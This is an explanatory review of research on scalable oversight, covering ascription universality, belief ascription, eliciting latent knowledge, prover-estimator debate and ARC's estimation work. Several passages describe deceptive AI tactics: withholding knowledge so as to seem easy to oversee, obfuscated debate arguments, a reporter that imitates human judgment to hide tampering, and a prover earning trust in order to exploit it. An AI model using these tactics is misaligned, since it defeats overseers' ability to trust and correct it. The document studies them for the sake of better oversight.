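If people hear only that O's estimate of X is 0.5, they know that the second or third row applies and think X is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If they also learn that O is nearly certain patch 1 is secure, the second row must apply, and their estimate of X rises to 1. The weaker condition therefore fails, even though O knows everything about both patches and S knows nothing more. To meet it, O would also need to know the private fact Y.

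We could weaken the condition further by letting people see all of O's beliefs before asking whether S's beliefs add anything. O passes in the patch example, because people can learn what they need from its separate beliefs about the two patches. But the reviewers who are always on the wrong side can also pass, since people who saw their opinions could reverse them. Passing in this way is no use in training if S's reward is O's own estimate, because nobody reverses the estimate before S receives it.

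People could simply tell O which patch they will install, but they can't easily put all their skills and background knowledge into words.

### Lucky guesses and careful work

O can dominate S even when S is right and O is wrong, because dominance depends on how people describe the two sides as well as on what the two sides conclude. Christiano gives the example of two computations with identical outputs, where one has the result written into it and the other works it out. People might trust only the second.

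The number 113,327 is prime. Someone who has checked only that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 might give it about a 0.32 chance of being prime, based on how common primes are at that size. One program tests every possible divisor and answers "prime". Another prints "prime" for every number. Let Φ be the property that the program gives "prime" a probability above 0.99. Learning Φ about the first program raises the person's estimate to nearly 1, matching the program's. Learning Φ about the second gives the person no information, so their estimate stays at 0.32 while the program's is 1, and only the first program passes on this question.

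Let S be a program that always prints "prime", and let O be an overseer that can't do the division and gives an estimate of 0.32. S happens to be right, but its answer gives no reason to change O's estimate. Dominance therefore doesn't require O to be closer to the truth on every question, which would be impossible. But to establish dominance, people need to know something about how O and S arrived at their answers, because comparing the answers isn't enough.

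However, O cannot dismiss every method it doesn't understand as a lucky guess. Suppose S searches through many simple programs for one that labels a set of training images correctly, then runs it on new images. No one knows why the winning program works, but on images held back from the search it was right 98% of the time when it answered "dog". If people learn that S has labelled a new, similar image "dog", they will think it about 98% likely to be a dog. O's estimates must average about 98% in such cases too. Christiano likewise concludes that when an opaque method's success gives people reason to trust it, O has to understand everything the method implies about the subject. A sophisticated classifier might imply much more than the label.

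### Proving it from a poorer vantage point

Dependence on 𝔼 becomes awkward when designers deliberately limit O's inputs. A person who answers arbitrarily long and strange inputs may behave badly on some of them, so several of Christiano's proposals show the people inside O only small, simple inputs. Those people then can't use knowledge that only larger inputs would bring out. Anyone outside O who has that knowledge knows something O doesn't, so from their perspective O can't dominate S, even if the restriction doesn't harm oversight.

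Christiano suggests evaluating such schemes from an "impoverished" vantage point that lacks the same knowledge. A commenter objected that people should by default trust this vantage point less than their own. In reply, Christiano imagined proving to someone that they would expect an AI to produce good outcomes if they didn't know much chemistry. The AI might still cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would foresee, but he thinks the person should be "pretty happy" with the result and should not, on the whole, expect a safety problem.

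Whether that is reassuring depends on what S knows. Suppose 10 of 1,000 designs for a factory would explode, and O gives each design a 1% chance of exploding, as would someone judging from a vantage point without any chemistry. If S knows no chemistry either, O can dominate it from that vantage point, and a chemist on the staff can catch the ten bad designs. If S does know chemistry, the result depends on whether someone at that vantage point could tell S's expertise from guesswork. If so, learning S's opinion would change their estimate and dominance fails, as it should. Otherwise, dominance can hold while S knows exactly which designs will explode. Christiano acknowledges in general terms that S may trick O while the perspective is "too weak to tell".

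He nevertheless thinks that if people *prove* that running an AI is a good idea, they will probably have to do it from an impoverished vantage point, because nobody could write everything they know into a proof. But he calls the need for such roundabout conclusions a sign that the definition is deficient, and he expects to replace it before anyone has a system that meets it only from an impoverished vantage point.

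*Nuances with ascription universality* describes an alternative property, which a system has if its explicit beliefs contain as much information, relative to what people currently know, as any other way of working out what it believes. Christiano replied that this is probably a better approach in the long run, though a little harder to use in his arguments. The property concerns how open a system is about its own beliefs and does not compare two agents. *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* points out that a light-sensitive streetlight would have the property, because it reveals the only information it has, which is whether it is dark, yet it would be useless as an overseer. The post tentatively suggests that the property should be required of S instead of O. If S had it, O could learn whatever S knew by asking.

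This alternative still depends on someone's vantage point. Christiano hopes for a definition that doesn't, probably one based directly on justified belief. O would have to match whatever S was justified in believing, and nobody's private facts would matter. Such a definition might also make it easier to show that a particular overseer qualifies. But he notes that philosophers have worked at length on very similar problems without making the progress this would require, and he sees no immediate way to start.

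## When the system's beliefs are not stated: ascription and universality

To compare O's beliefs with S's, we need to know what each of them believes. We can learn O's beliefs by asking. If O says that a patch is probably secure, *Towards formalizing universality* counts that as O's belief. This method would miss the beliefs of a Spanish speaker questioned in English, or of someone who answers dishonestly, but such misses are safe when the method is applied to O, because an overseer that doesn't report what it knows only looks less informed and may fail a test it could have passed.

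Using the same method for S is dangerous, because S could make itself easier to dominate by revealing less of what it knows. It did this in the previous section, when it answered 0.5 about every program despite knowing about the traps. People therefore need a way to determine S's beliefs without relying on what S reports. Christiano calls this ascribing beliefs to S.

### Ways to ascribe beliefs

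Christiano's methods apply to any computation C, including S. We can treat C's answers as evidence of what it believes. For example, if C predicts that a bridge will carry ten lorries and collapse under eleven, it has some belief about the bridge's strength, even if nobody asked about that.

One can also infer C's beliefs by assuming that it has a goal and asking which beliefs would make its choices sensible. If a chess program is trying to win, its moves may show that it expects black to win a certain line of play, or that it values a pawn at three tempi (a tempo is a turn gained or lost).

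Another method is to look at how C's output depends on the facts. Two programs in the previous section called 113,327 prime. Only the one that tested every divisor would have answered differently if the number had been composite, so by this method only that program knows the number is prime. But 113,327 could not have been composite, and Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make "would have" precise for impossible situations.

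One can also ascribe beliefs to C under particular conditions, or to a part of C. A system that answers differently in Spanish and English can have two sets of beliefs. If part of a program arranges data in memory efficiently, that part has beliefs about how the program will use the data.

These methods can give different results for the same system. If we assume the chess program is trying to win, its moves reveal beliefs about chess, but if we assume it is trying to look human, they reveal beliefs about what a person would play. Christiano doubts that there is a unique correct reading, even for people. He requires O to dominate the beliefs that *every* reasonable ascription gives, so knowledge that S has in a form that one method overlooks still counts.

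### When the ascription does the hard work

The definition has to rule out some ascriptions as unreasonable. Otherwise, an ascription could run its own primality test on a number and credit a thermostat with the result, and the thermostat would count as knowing more arithmetic than most overseers. Christiano's intuition is that a reasonable ascription must not do the hard work itself. He calls this the least formal part of his definition and relies on examples to convey what he means.

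Silly ascriptions are not a problem in themselves. Christiano would allow one that credits an addition program with fixed beliefs about what pleases God. Learning that the program "believes" this gives people no reason to change their minds, so O can ignore it. C is hard to dominate only when it does work that makes its beliefs accurate. The thermostat's beliefs are a problem because the ascription, rather than the thermostat, did the work that made them accurate.

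Interpretability research has produced an exact version of this problem. Researchers often say that a network implements an algorithm if they can find a map from the network's internal activity to the algorithm's variables, such that altering the activity changes the output as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network maps onto any algorithm. The paper also reports maps that worked perfectly for language models with random weights, so that models that had learned nothing appeared to implement an algorithm for identifying the indirect object of a sentence.

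Allowing only linear maps avoids this result but would miss any information that a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map may be. They found that simpler maps suffice as training progresses, so the complexity of the map might indicate how much of the computation the network does itself.

### Matching the overseer to the system

Some computation will always have more sophisticated beliefs than any given overseer. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, with a member O[C] for each computation C. The family is ascription universal if, for every C and every reasonable ascription α,

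O[C] dominates α(C),

where α(C) is the set of beliefs that α ascribes to C. He wants O[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal Turing machine can run any other machine's program with a modest slowdown. For instance, a procedure with a budget of kn might dominate procedures of the same kind with a budget of n, for some constant k.

In the idealised version, O[C] depends only on how complex C is, so two equally complex computations get the same overseer. Christiano has in mind procedures that include perfect optimisation, such as giving O the most informative advice string of about the same length as C's description. For the program with a hidden trap, the best advice would be the 64-bit input that triggers the trap, which O could confirm with one calculation. But finding that input would take the 585-year search that made the trap hard to detect.

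In the practical version, no one can optimise perfectly, but O[C] may inspect C. If O can see S choosing the input and computing the stored number from it, O doesn't have to search. One of Christiano's candidates is a debate between AI systems that share S's weights and activations throughout its training. Another combines tools for interpreting S with HCH, an idealised procedure in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of the same procedure on subquestions. He doesn't expect a practical version to be universal unless its idealised counterpart is, and he thinks all his practical candidates would need additional mechanisms.

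### Programs that work for unknown reasons

Most of the computations that Christiano considers hard to dominate work like the image classifier in the previous section. C searches through many programs for one, f, that correctly answers a set of past questions, then runs f on new questions. Christiano imagines O as a careful Bayesian that weighs each hypothesis by its prior probability and by how well it predicts the data.

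Suppose f deduces its answers from axioms, one of which is that Bob's eyes twitch more often when he is bluffing at poker. O can follow the deductions and test the axiom. Say the axiom puts the chance of a twitch at 60% for bluffs and 20% for honest bets, and the only alternative is 40% for both. Bob's eyes twitched in 30 of 50 bluffs and 10 of 50 honest bets. This record is about 5,600 times as likely under the axiom as under the alternative, so if O started with 1% confidence in the axiom, it ends with 98%. O can then follow f's deductions about new hands. The main assumption is that O understands the terms in which f states its axioms.

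That assumption is less plausible when f answers questions by simulating physics. O can again use f's record to confirm that the simulation is accurate. But if f simulates a room containing Alice and Bob atom by atom, a reasonable ascription might credit C with extensive beliefs about them. To match those beliefs, O has to work out which atoms make up Bob and what their motions imply about him. Christiano suggests that O search for a "bridging" hypothesis that links the atoms to the people, and accept the one that best explains what O already knows about people. He conjectures that this search is not much harder than the search that found f, because physics that predicts facts about people must already encode part of the link.

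His example of unfamiliar reasoning is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. It fills in a table A with a row and a column for each of many propositions. Let Y₀ be 1 if the market rises and 0 if it doesn't, and define Y₁, Y₂ and so on the same way for the other propositions. The entry A(i, j) plays the role of 𝔼[Y_i × Y_j], the probability that propositions i and j are both true. The entries must obey certain rules that such probabilities obey. Among the tables that qualify, the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries, and outputs A(0, 0) as its forecast.

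Suppose there are only three propositions. Y₁ is certainly true, and Y₂ says that the central bank will cut interest rates, which in this example guarantees that the market will rise. If p is the probability of a rise and q the probability of a cut, the determinant is

q × (1 − p) × (p − q),

and it is largest when p = 2/3 and q = 1/3. The program announces 2/3. Its table also contains a 1/3 chance of a rate cut, which it never announces, but which an ascription can count as one of C's beliefs.

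In this small case, the program gives the same answer as someone who treats the three remaining possibilities as equally likely. With thousands of propositions, there may be no explanation of its answer that O could find or follow. O can easily learn from the record alone that the program's forecasts of the market are good. To learn whether to trust the 1/3, O has to work out which row represents rate cuts and why the procedure succeeds. Christiano compares two explanations. The first is that the procedure just happens to produce good forecasts, and the second is that tables with larger determinants tend to describe the world more accurately. The second explains both the program's rules and its success, so he hopes it will be simpler overall and have a higher prior. If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior, an explanation that is ten bits shorter starts out about 1,000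 times as probable. But nobody has measured these lengths, and Christiano says he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applies here.

A process can also design a new reasoner and use it with little testing. People who write a program that searches for proofs and checks them will trust its results before it has a track record, because they understand why it should work. If f designs a reasoner g in this way, O has no track record of g to learn from. Christiano's solution is for O to dominate f first. O then knows whatever justified f in trusting g, and can use it to dominate g. This assumes that O's method for dominating f still works once O is better informed. Christiano worries less about this case than about programs that work but are opaque.

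### The lookup table

Evan Hubinger points out in *Nuances with ascription universality* that a system can be dangerous without containing any dangerous beliefs. If a system that deceives its developers were replaced with a table of its output for every input, the table would behave just as deceptively, but someone who looked inside it for a hidden plan would find only a list of inputs and outputs. Real systems won't be giant tables, but training could have a similar effect if it stores the results of a more capable system's planning in a simpler one.

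Christiano replied that O should have to dominate the training process that produced the table, which may not be easy, even though the table itself is easy to dominate. In the trap example, an entry in the table might read "submit program 17". The process that wrote the entry had information about why to submit that program, which the table does not contain. This reply saves the definition but makes it harder to satisfy. Even perfect tools for inspecting the finished system would not be enough if people couldn't also inspect what happened in training.

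The lookup table is also a problem for the alternative definition in Hubinger's post (see the previous section), which concerns how open a system is about its own beliefs. If beliefs are ascribed based only on what is inside the finished system, the deceptive table could satisfy that definition.

### One behaviour, several sets of beliefs

Someone who watches a chess player give away a queen can conclude that the player wants to win and overlooked the threat, or that the player saw the threat and wants to lose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) holds that favouring simple explanations does not settle such questions about what an agent wants. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that beliefs have the same problem. On this view, people who interpret an imperfectly rational system decide what it believes instead of discovering it.

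Christiano's definition partly avoids the objection, since O has to dominate the beliefs on every reasonable interpretation. But this helps only if people can list the interpretations that matter, and different interpretations can lead to opposite predictions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works in its training environment. People then want to use it on patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the disease fit all the training data, and the AI might have learned either.

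| Treatment | Success rate in training, both models | Success rate with the drug, model A | Success rate with the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI that has learned model A will give the new patients treatment 1, and one that has learned model B will give them treatment 0. Nothing in the training data shows which treatment an AI will give. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour sometimes narrows the range enough to rule out an action.

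Observing a system in more environments makes it easier to infer its beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep performing well when someone changes how their environment works. If an agent's choices fall short of the best possible by at most δ under every such change, they reveal an approximate model of the parts of the environment that matter to its goal. The model's error shrinks to zero as δ does. However, recovering the model requires knowing the agent's goal, which an overseer often doesn't know for certain. An S whose goal is approval and an S whose goal is good outcomes may act alike in every case observed so far.

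Whether language models behave as if they had beliefs is partly an empirical question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each of nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, a party game with hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. The models had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision for others, such as whether to accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether they could predict a model's answers about each case from a single number z, which they treated as the model's degree of belief.

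They had to guard against an ascription that does the hard work, since one real number can encode any behaviour if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough. They therefore required the chance of choosing an action to rise steadily with z:

logit Pr(action) = c + b × logit(z), with b > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). With b = 4 and c = 2.77, for example, a model takes the action 6% of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is 1/3, and 94% of the time when z is 0.5.

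This rule worked well for the most capable models. When Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others, they ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the best models, a single stated probability was over 90% as useful for these predictions as all the other answers together. Weaker models were much less consistent, and their decisions changed when the same choice came in a different form, such as a bet.

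These results make it reasonable to speak of capable models' beliefs, but don't show that the models state everything they know. If S answered all 16 questions as though it held the same false belief, this method would attribute that belief to S.

The beliefs also depend partly on the run. Smolin and Wilder had two models begin reasoning about a case several times, and then continued each beginning several times. The choice of beginning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for a case. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A researcher who changes the description to test a model's beliefs may be unable to tell whether the model now believes something else, is playing along or is trying to mislead. An overseer therefore has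 to keep up with what S believes on a particular run, which may differ from what the same model believed on the previous one.

### Does O have to reverse-engineer S?

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, asked whether O would have to work out and reproduce how S reasons. If so, training S would resemble programming it by hand in many small steps, and he doubted this could compete with ordinary machine learning. Christiano replied that O has to understand only what facts S knows, not everything S does. His example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The fitted line probably doesn't know anything its user doesn't, yet running the regression is much easier than designing the line by hand.

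O may also trust a method because it has worked so far. Suppose an AI theorem-prover has intuitions like those of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, and everything it has claimed has turned out to be provable. O can rely on its next claim without knowing where the intuitions come from. This is harder to justify if the prover also uses these intuitions to make claims that nobody can check. "The prover's claims are true" and "the prover's claims are true whenever someone can check them" fit the record equally well, so O can favour the first hypothesis only if O assigns it a higher prior.

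Wei Dai worried that O might end up almost 50% confident in the wrong hypothesis. Christiano questioned that figure and thought that a prover of this kind would probably not be catastrophic unless it was acting strategically, for example by telling the truth to earn trust that it could exploit later. In that case, O would have to know about something happening inside the prover that its claims did not show.

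### Eliciting latent knowledge

One could instead try to train S to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still looks fine. To predict that video, the AI must in some sense have represented the tampering. The goal is to add a "reporter" that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

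People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer. Training could produce a direct translator, which puts what the AI has worked out into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases. If people label them all correctly, both reporters score 1,000, and nothing in the data favours the translator. If people mislabel 10 cases, a perfect translator scores 990 and a perfect simulator still scores 1,000, because it copies the mistakes. After training, the simulator will say the diamond is safe whenever the AI finds a plan that would fool people.

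Better-informed people would make the simulator more accurate, and AI assistants could help inform them. Christiano and colleagues argue that this may not be enough, even if methods such as debate work as well as anyone hopes. Training automatically adjusts a network towards whatever predicts well, and it may produce some knowledge with far less computation than any process of explanation could. An overseer that depends on explanations would then need much more computation than S, whereas Christiano wanted O[C] to need only slightly more than C.

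One could also train the reporter to be simple, since a simulator needs a whole model of human thinking and a translator needs only a dictionary. But the dictionary may grow as the AI's own model of the world becomes larger and stranger, while the model of human thinking stays the same size, so eventually the simulator would be simpler. Christiano and his co-authors think penalising slow reporters is more promising, because a translator can reuse work that the AI has already done, but they don't know of a training set that would make this advantage reliable.

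According to ARC, the research organisation that published the work, the core difficulty is learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. O had the same difficulty in linking simulated atoms to Alice and Bob. Christiano and his co-authors do not formally define knowledge, but they list signs of it and leave the final decision about whether an AI knows something to human judgment. Some feature of the AI's computation should reliably track the fact in question, and this tracking should be part of why the AI performs well. This approach resembles ascribing beliefs by how outputs depend on facts, because both rely on what would have happened if the facts had been different.

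Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make part of the problem exact. They represent S's beliefs as a model of how the world works. An answer y to a question about Y is truthful if Y = y, and honest if

Pr_S(Y = y | what S observes) ≥ Pr_S(Y = y′ | what S observes)

for every other possible answer y′. An honest S can therefore be wrong. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that S can learn to predict, every S that performs as well as possible under all conditions will tell the evaluator what it already thinks. Even if the evaluator is always right in training, the same thing *may* happen if the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation and the training method is indifferent between equally capable systems.

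The result shows that such training can't guarantee an honest S, not that it will produce a dishonest one. Friedl and colleagues also assume that S and the people questioning it describe the world with the same variables, so their proof does not address the problem of translation. The theorem also does not cover training methods that favour honest systems over equally capable dishonest ones, for example by examining how they reach their answers.

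## Proving that a limited overseer's estimates are good enough

Even when nobody can evaluate an action, people might be able to prove something about O in advance. None of the constructions below comes with a proof of dominance, but most have a theorem that proves part of it for a particular overseer and class of rivals.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One AI system gives an answer, a second tries to show that it is wrong, and a human judge decides who won. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Suppose S submits a large change to a program, and the critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. S defends the function by tracing through it, the critic disputes one step of the trace, and eventually they disagree only about which version of a software library is installed, which the judge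 can look up. Irving and his co-authors proved that debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle much harder questions than it could alone.

Their proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A real critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

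For example, let x be the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of them does. The honest debater knows this but has to guess which range to challenge. If the debaters split the chosen range into ten and then repeat this once, the honest debater has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up with the range that contains the factor. In the other 999 cases, the judge sees a small range with no factor in it and sides with the dishonest debater.

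An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people could check. This gives up debate's main attraction, which is that debaters can go straight to the disputed part of an argument too long to write out.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. The critic becomes an estimator, whose only task is to give probabilities. The system defending the answer, the prover, has to show that these probabilities are wrong. The prover first answers the question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has four steps:

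1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into k subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. If these probabilities imply a different probability for the current claim, the prover wins the difference if it named the right direction and loses it if it named the wrong one.
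4. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round a person judges the remaining claim, and that verdict takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

In the example, the estimator says that x is certainly not prime and gives each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor. This is consistent, because the estimator is sure that exactly one range contains it. The prover picks a range, and the estimator gives each of its ten parts a 1% chance. After a third split the chance is 0.1%. Suppose the prover says that this is too high. If it can't tell the ranges apart, a person will find no factor 999 times in 1,000, and the prover will win 0.001. The other time it will lose 0.999. Its average gain is

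0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

Hiding the flaw earns the prover nothing, even though the estimator never finds it.

A prover that had made x by multiplying two primes would know where the factor was. It could always pick a range without the factor and win 0.001 every time. But an estimator that could predict these picks would lower its probabilities for them, so the theorem lets the estimator consult the prover's strategy. For every prover strategy there is then an estimator that keeps the prover's average payment to at most

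Pr(the prover's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here d is the number of levels of splitting, η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by computing more, and ρ measures how fragile the prover's arguments may be. The estimator's probabilities achieve this by passing a form of outcome indistinguishability whose tests use the prover's answers.

An honest prover must also be able to win, and for this the protocol needs stable arguments. Without stability, the estimator could be very wrong about a claim while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim. A set of subclaims is ρ-stable if

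Pr(the conclusion comes out wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of coming out wrong. Suppose the claim is that more than half of six studies support a drug, and four do. Overturning one of the four at random gives each a 25% chance of being wrong and always destroys the majority, so ρ is 4. It is still 4 if 400 of 600 studies support the drug. A proof in which every step must be right is more fragile. With 600 steps, each can have just a 1 in 600 chance of being wrong while the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 600.

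Stability limits how well the estimator can hide an error. With ρ = 4, an estimator that is off by 0.8 on a claim, and gives consistent probabilities for its subclaims, must be off by at least 0.2 on one of them, and then by at least 0.05 on some part of that subclaim. Rewards grow fourfold each round to offset the shrinking minimum error. A prover that knows the answer to every subclaim can follow the largest error down until the estimator contradicts itself or a person sees the mistake, and its average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator. A prover that can support a true answer only with unstable arguments loses, because the protocol can't distinguish those arguments from obfuscated ones.

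The value of ρ also determines how many training debates the protocol saves. If each claim has k subclaims and the debate has d levels, a critic that picks subclaims at random needs about k^d debates before one of them exposes a flaw. Prover-estimator debate needs about ρ^d to give a useful signal. With k = 6, ρ = 4 and d = 8, that is about 65,000 debates instead of 1.7 million. But if the prover keeps splitting a million-step proof in half, k = ρ = 2 and the protocol saves nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims.

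The estimator's computation may be a bigger obstacle. In the eight-level example, the payment bound for a prover that is right 90% of the time is only about 0.0000004 lower than for one that is always right. The margin η has to be smaller than this difference, and the bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/η², which is about seven trillion here, before other factors. Another theorem, about where training should settle, implies that the prover would answer more than 95% of questions correctly. In this example, the theorem applies only if the prover lacks a stable argument or doesn't know the answers on at most about 1 in 26 million questions. Training might do much better than these bounds, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

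The proof also does not provide a usable estimator. Constructing the estimator in the proof requires the true answers at every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on training to find a usable one. They also assume that people judge the final claims correctly and that the questions come from a fixed source. A program that S wrote with a trap in it does not clearly fit the second assumption. The theorem's original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which led to an error that three of the researchers found and fixed in a later version.

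The paper reports no experiments, but Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested an ordinary form of debate, with AI models as judges, on three sets of expert-level questions. The judges were right 49.2% of the time, compared with 62.1% when the two systems instead looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their minds. However, Jiang and colleagues assume that the systems follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model could defeat either method.

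### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

Debate relies on an opponent to bring out what S knows. An overseer could also receive arguments directly, but it would then need a sound way to turn them into estimates. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask what such a method should look like. They consider an algorithm G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). The value of Y is already fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from calculations that nobody has done.

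In their example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, G should treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and estimate 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the true sum.

Christiano and colleagues propose that G should not be able to predict its own errors. One version of this is

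G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever Π contains all the arguments in Π′. Before reading more arguments, G should expect its later estimate to equal its present one. A stronger version, called error orthogonality, is

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

whenever Π contains both Π₁ and Π₂.

This has nearly the same form as dominance, which requires 𝔼[1(Φ) × (X − 𝔼_O[X])] = 0. We can take O to be G with the arguments Π, S to be G with Π₁, and the vantage point to be G with Π₂. O's errors must then be unpredictable from S's estimates. Dominance is broader because it allows any nice property of both sets of beliefs and does not require O, S and the vantage point to use the same algorithm.

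Error orthogonality also applies only if O has every argument that S has. Suppose O has no arguments and S has the proof about √101. O's estimate of the sum is 90, and its error tends to be higher when S's estimate of the digit is higher. The left side of the equation is then 8.25, the variance of a random digit, instead of 0. The trapped program is similar, because S has the decisive argument and O does not.

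Even for an O that has all the arguments, these conditions don't specify how to build G. G could satisfy the simpler one by detecting questions about its own later estimates and returning its present estimate, however bad. To avoid this, Christiano and colleagues tried requiring that G's errors average to zero over a known distribution of problems, even when weighted by the values of chosen predictors. In one case they proved that computing a linear estimator with this property is at least as hard as a class of counting problems that nobody expects to solve efficiently. In another, the estimator sometimes gave negative values for quantities that had to be positive. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

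### Matching the accuracy of sampling

ARC has since turned to a target that is easier to check. Suppose an automatic detector labels a network's outputs as catastrophic or safe, and people want to know how often the network would produce a catastrophic one. They could run it on random inputs and count, but this is very slow if catastrophes are rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who understood the structure could estimate the three chances separately with about three million runs.

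ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has a fairly short explanation that would make such estimates possible. In the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, an algorithm that had the explanation should achieve

squared error ≤ ε² × Var(output),

which is what sampling achieves on average. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of this, but gives an example. Suppose the only available argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the algorithm then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. It should count those 100 outputs as 1 and continue to expect 0 from all the others, because it has seen no reason why they should be similar.

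To keep an explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC requires the algorithm to answer questions chosen at random from a family that is meant to be too large for a short explanation to list every answer. In another version of the principle, a second algorithm follows the network's training and builds the explanation in about the time that training takes. This would help with the lookup table in the previous section, because O would have information about how training produced the entries. People might not understand the explanation, and the estimate would be only as good as the detector. ARC treats the possibility that S could fool the detector as a separate problem.

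ARC has proved a result of this kind for simple networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) presents a method that starts with the means and correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. It also tracks higher-order statistics when more accuracy is needed. For networks with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of ε, while this method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method outperformed sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

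The theorem covers only an average over untrained networks, and training can create structure that the method would miss. *Competing with sampling* notes that even in a two-layer network, the statistics that the method drops can become the most important ones if the second layer is badly chosen. ARC reports substantial progress, but no complete solution, for networks in which only the second layer is trained.

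### Checks by people who make mistakes

Prover-estimator debate assumes that the person in the last round judges correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for mistakes. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. Here the verifier is a person reviewing one fixed claim from an AI system. In each round the person chooses a check, the system supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. The person rejects the claim if any check fails. The aim is to keep the chance of accepting a false claim below δ and of rejecting a true one below γ.

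Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does so. If every botched check passes, a false claim passes a round with probability

b = 1 − c × (1 − q).

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/b, and a failed check sets it to 0. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ. If the claim is false, the average score never rises above 1, so the score has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ, however the system adapts its answers. If the claim is true and the system gives an adequate answer with probability at least a each time, n checks all pass with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ.

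Zhang and colleagues work through an example in which a person checks the product of two matrices using Freivalds' test, which multiplies both sides of the equation by a random list of 0s and 1s and compares the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so q = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues set δ to 5% and γ to 10%, and assume that a is 0.99. Their results imply that c is about 0.9915, which makes b about 0.504. In the table, these values stay fixed while the number of checks varies.

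| Checks passed | Score (20 needed) | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.5 | 6.5% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 30.7 | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 60.8 | 1.6% | 89.4% |

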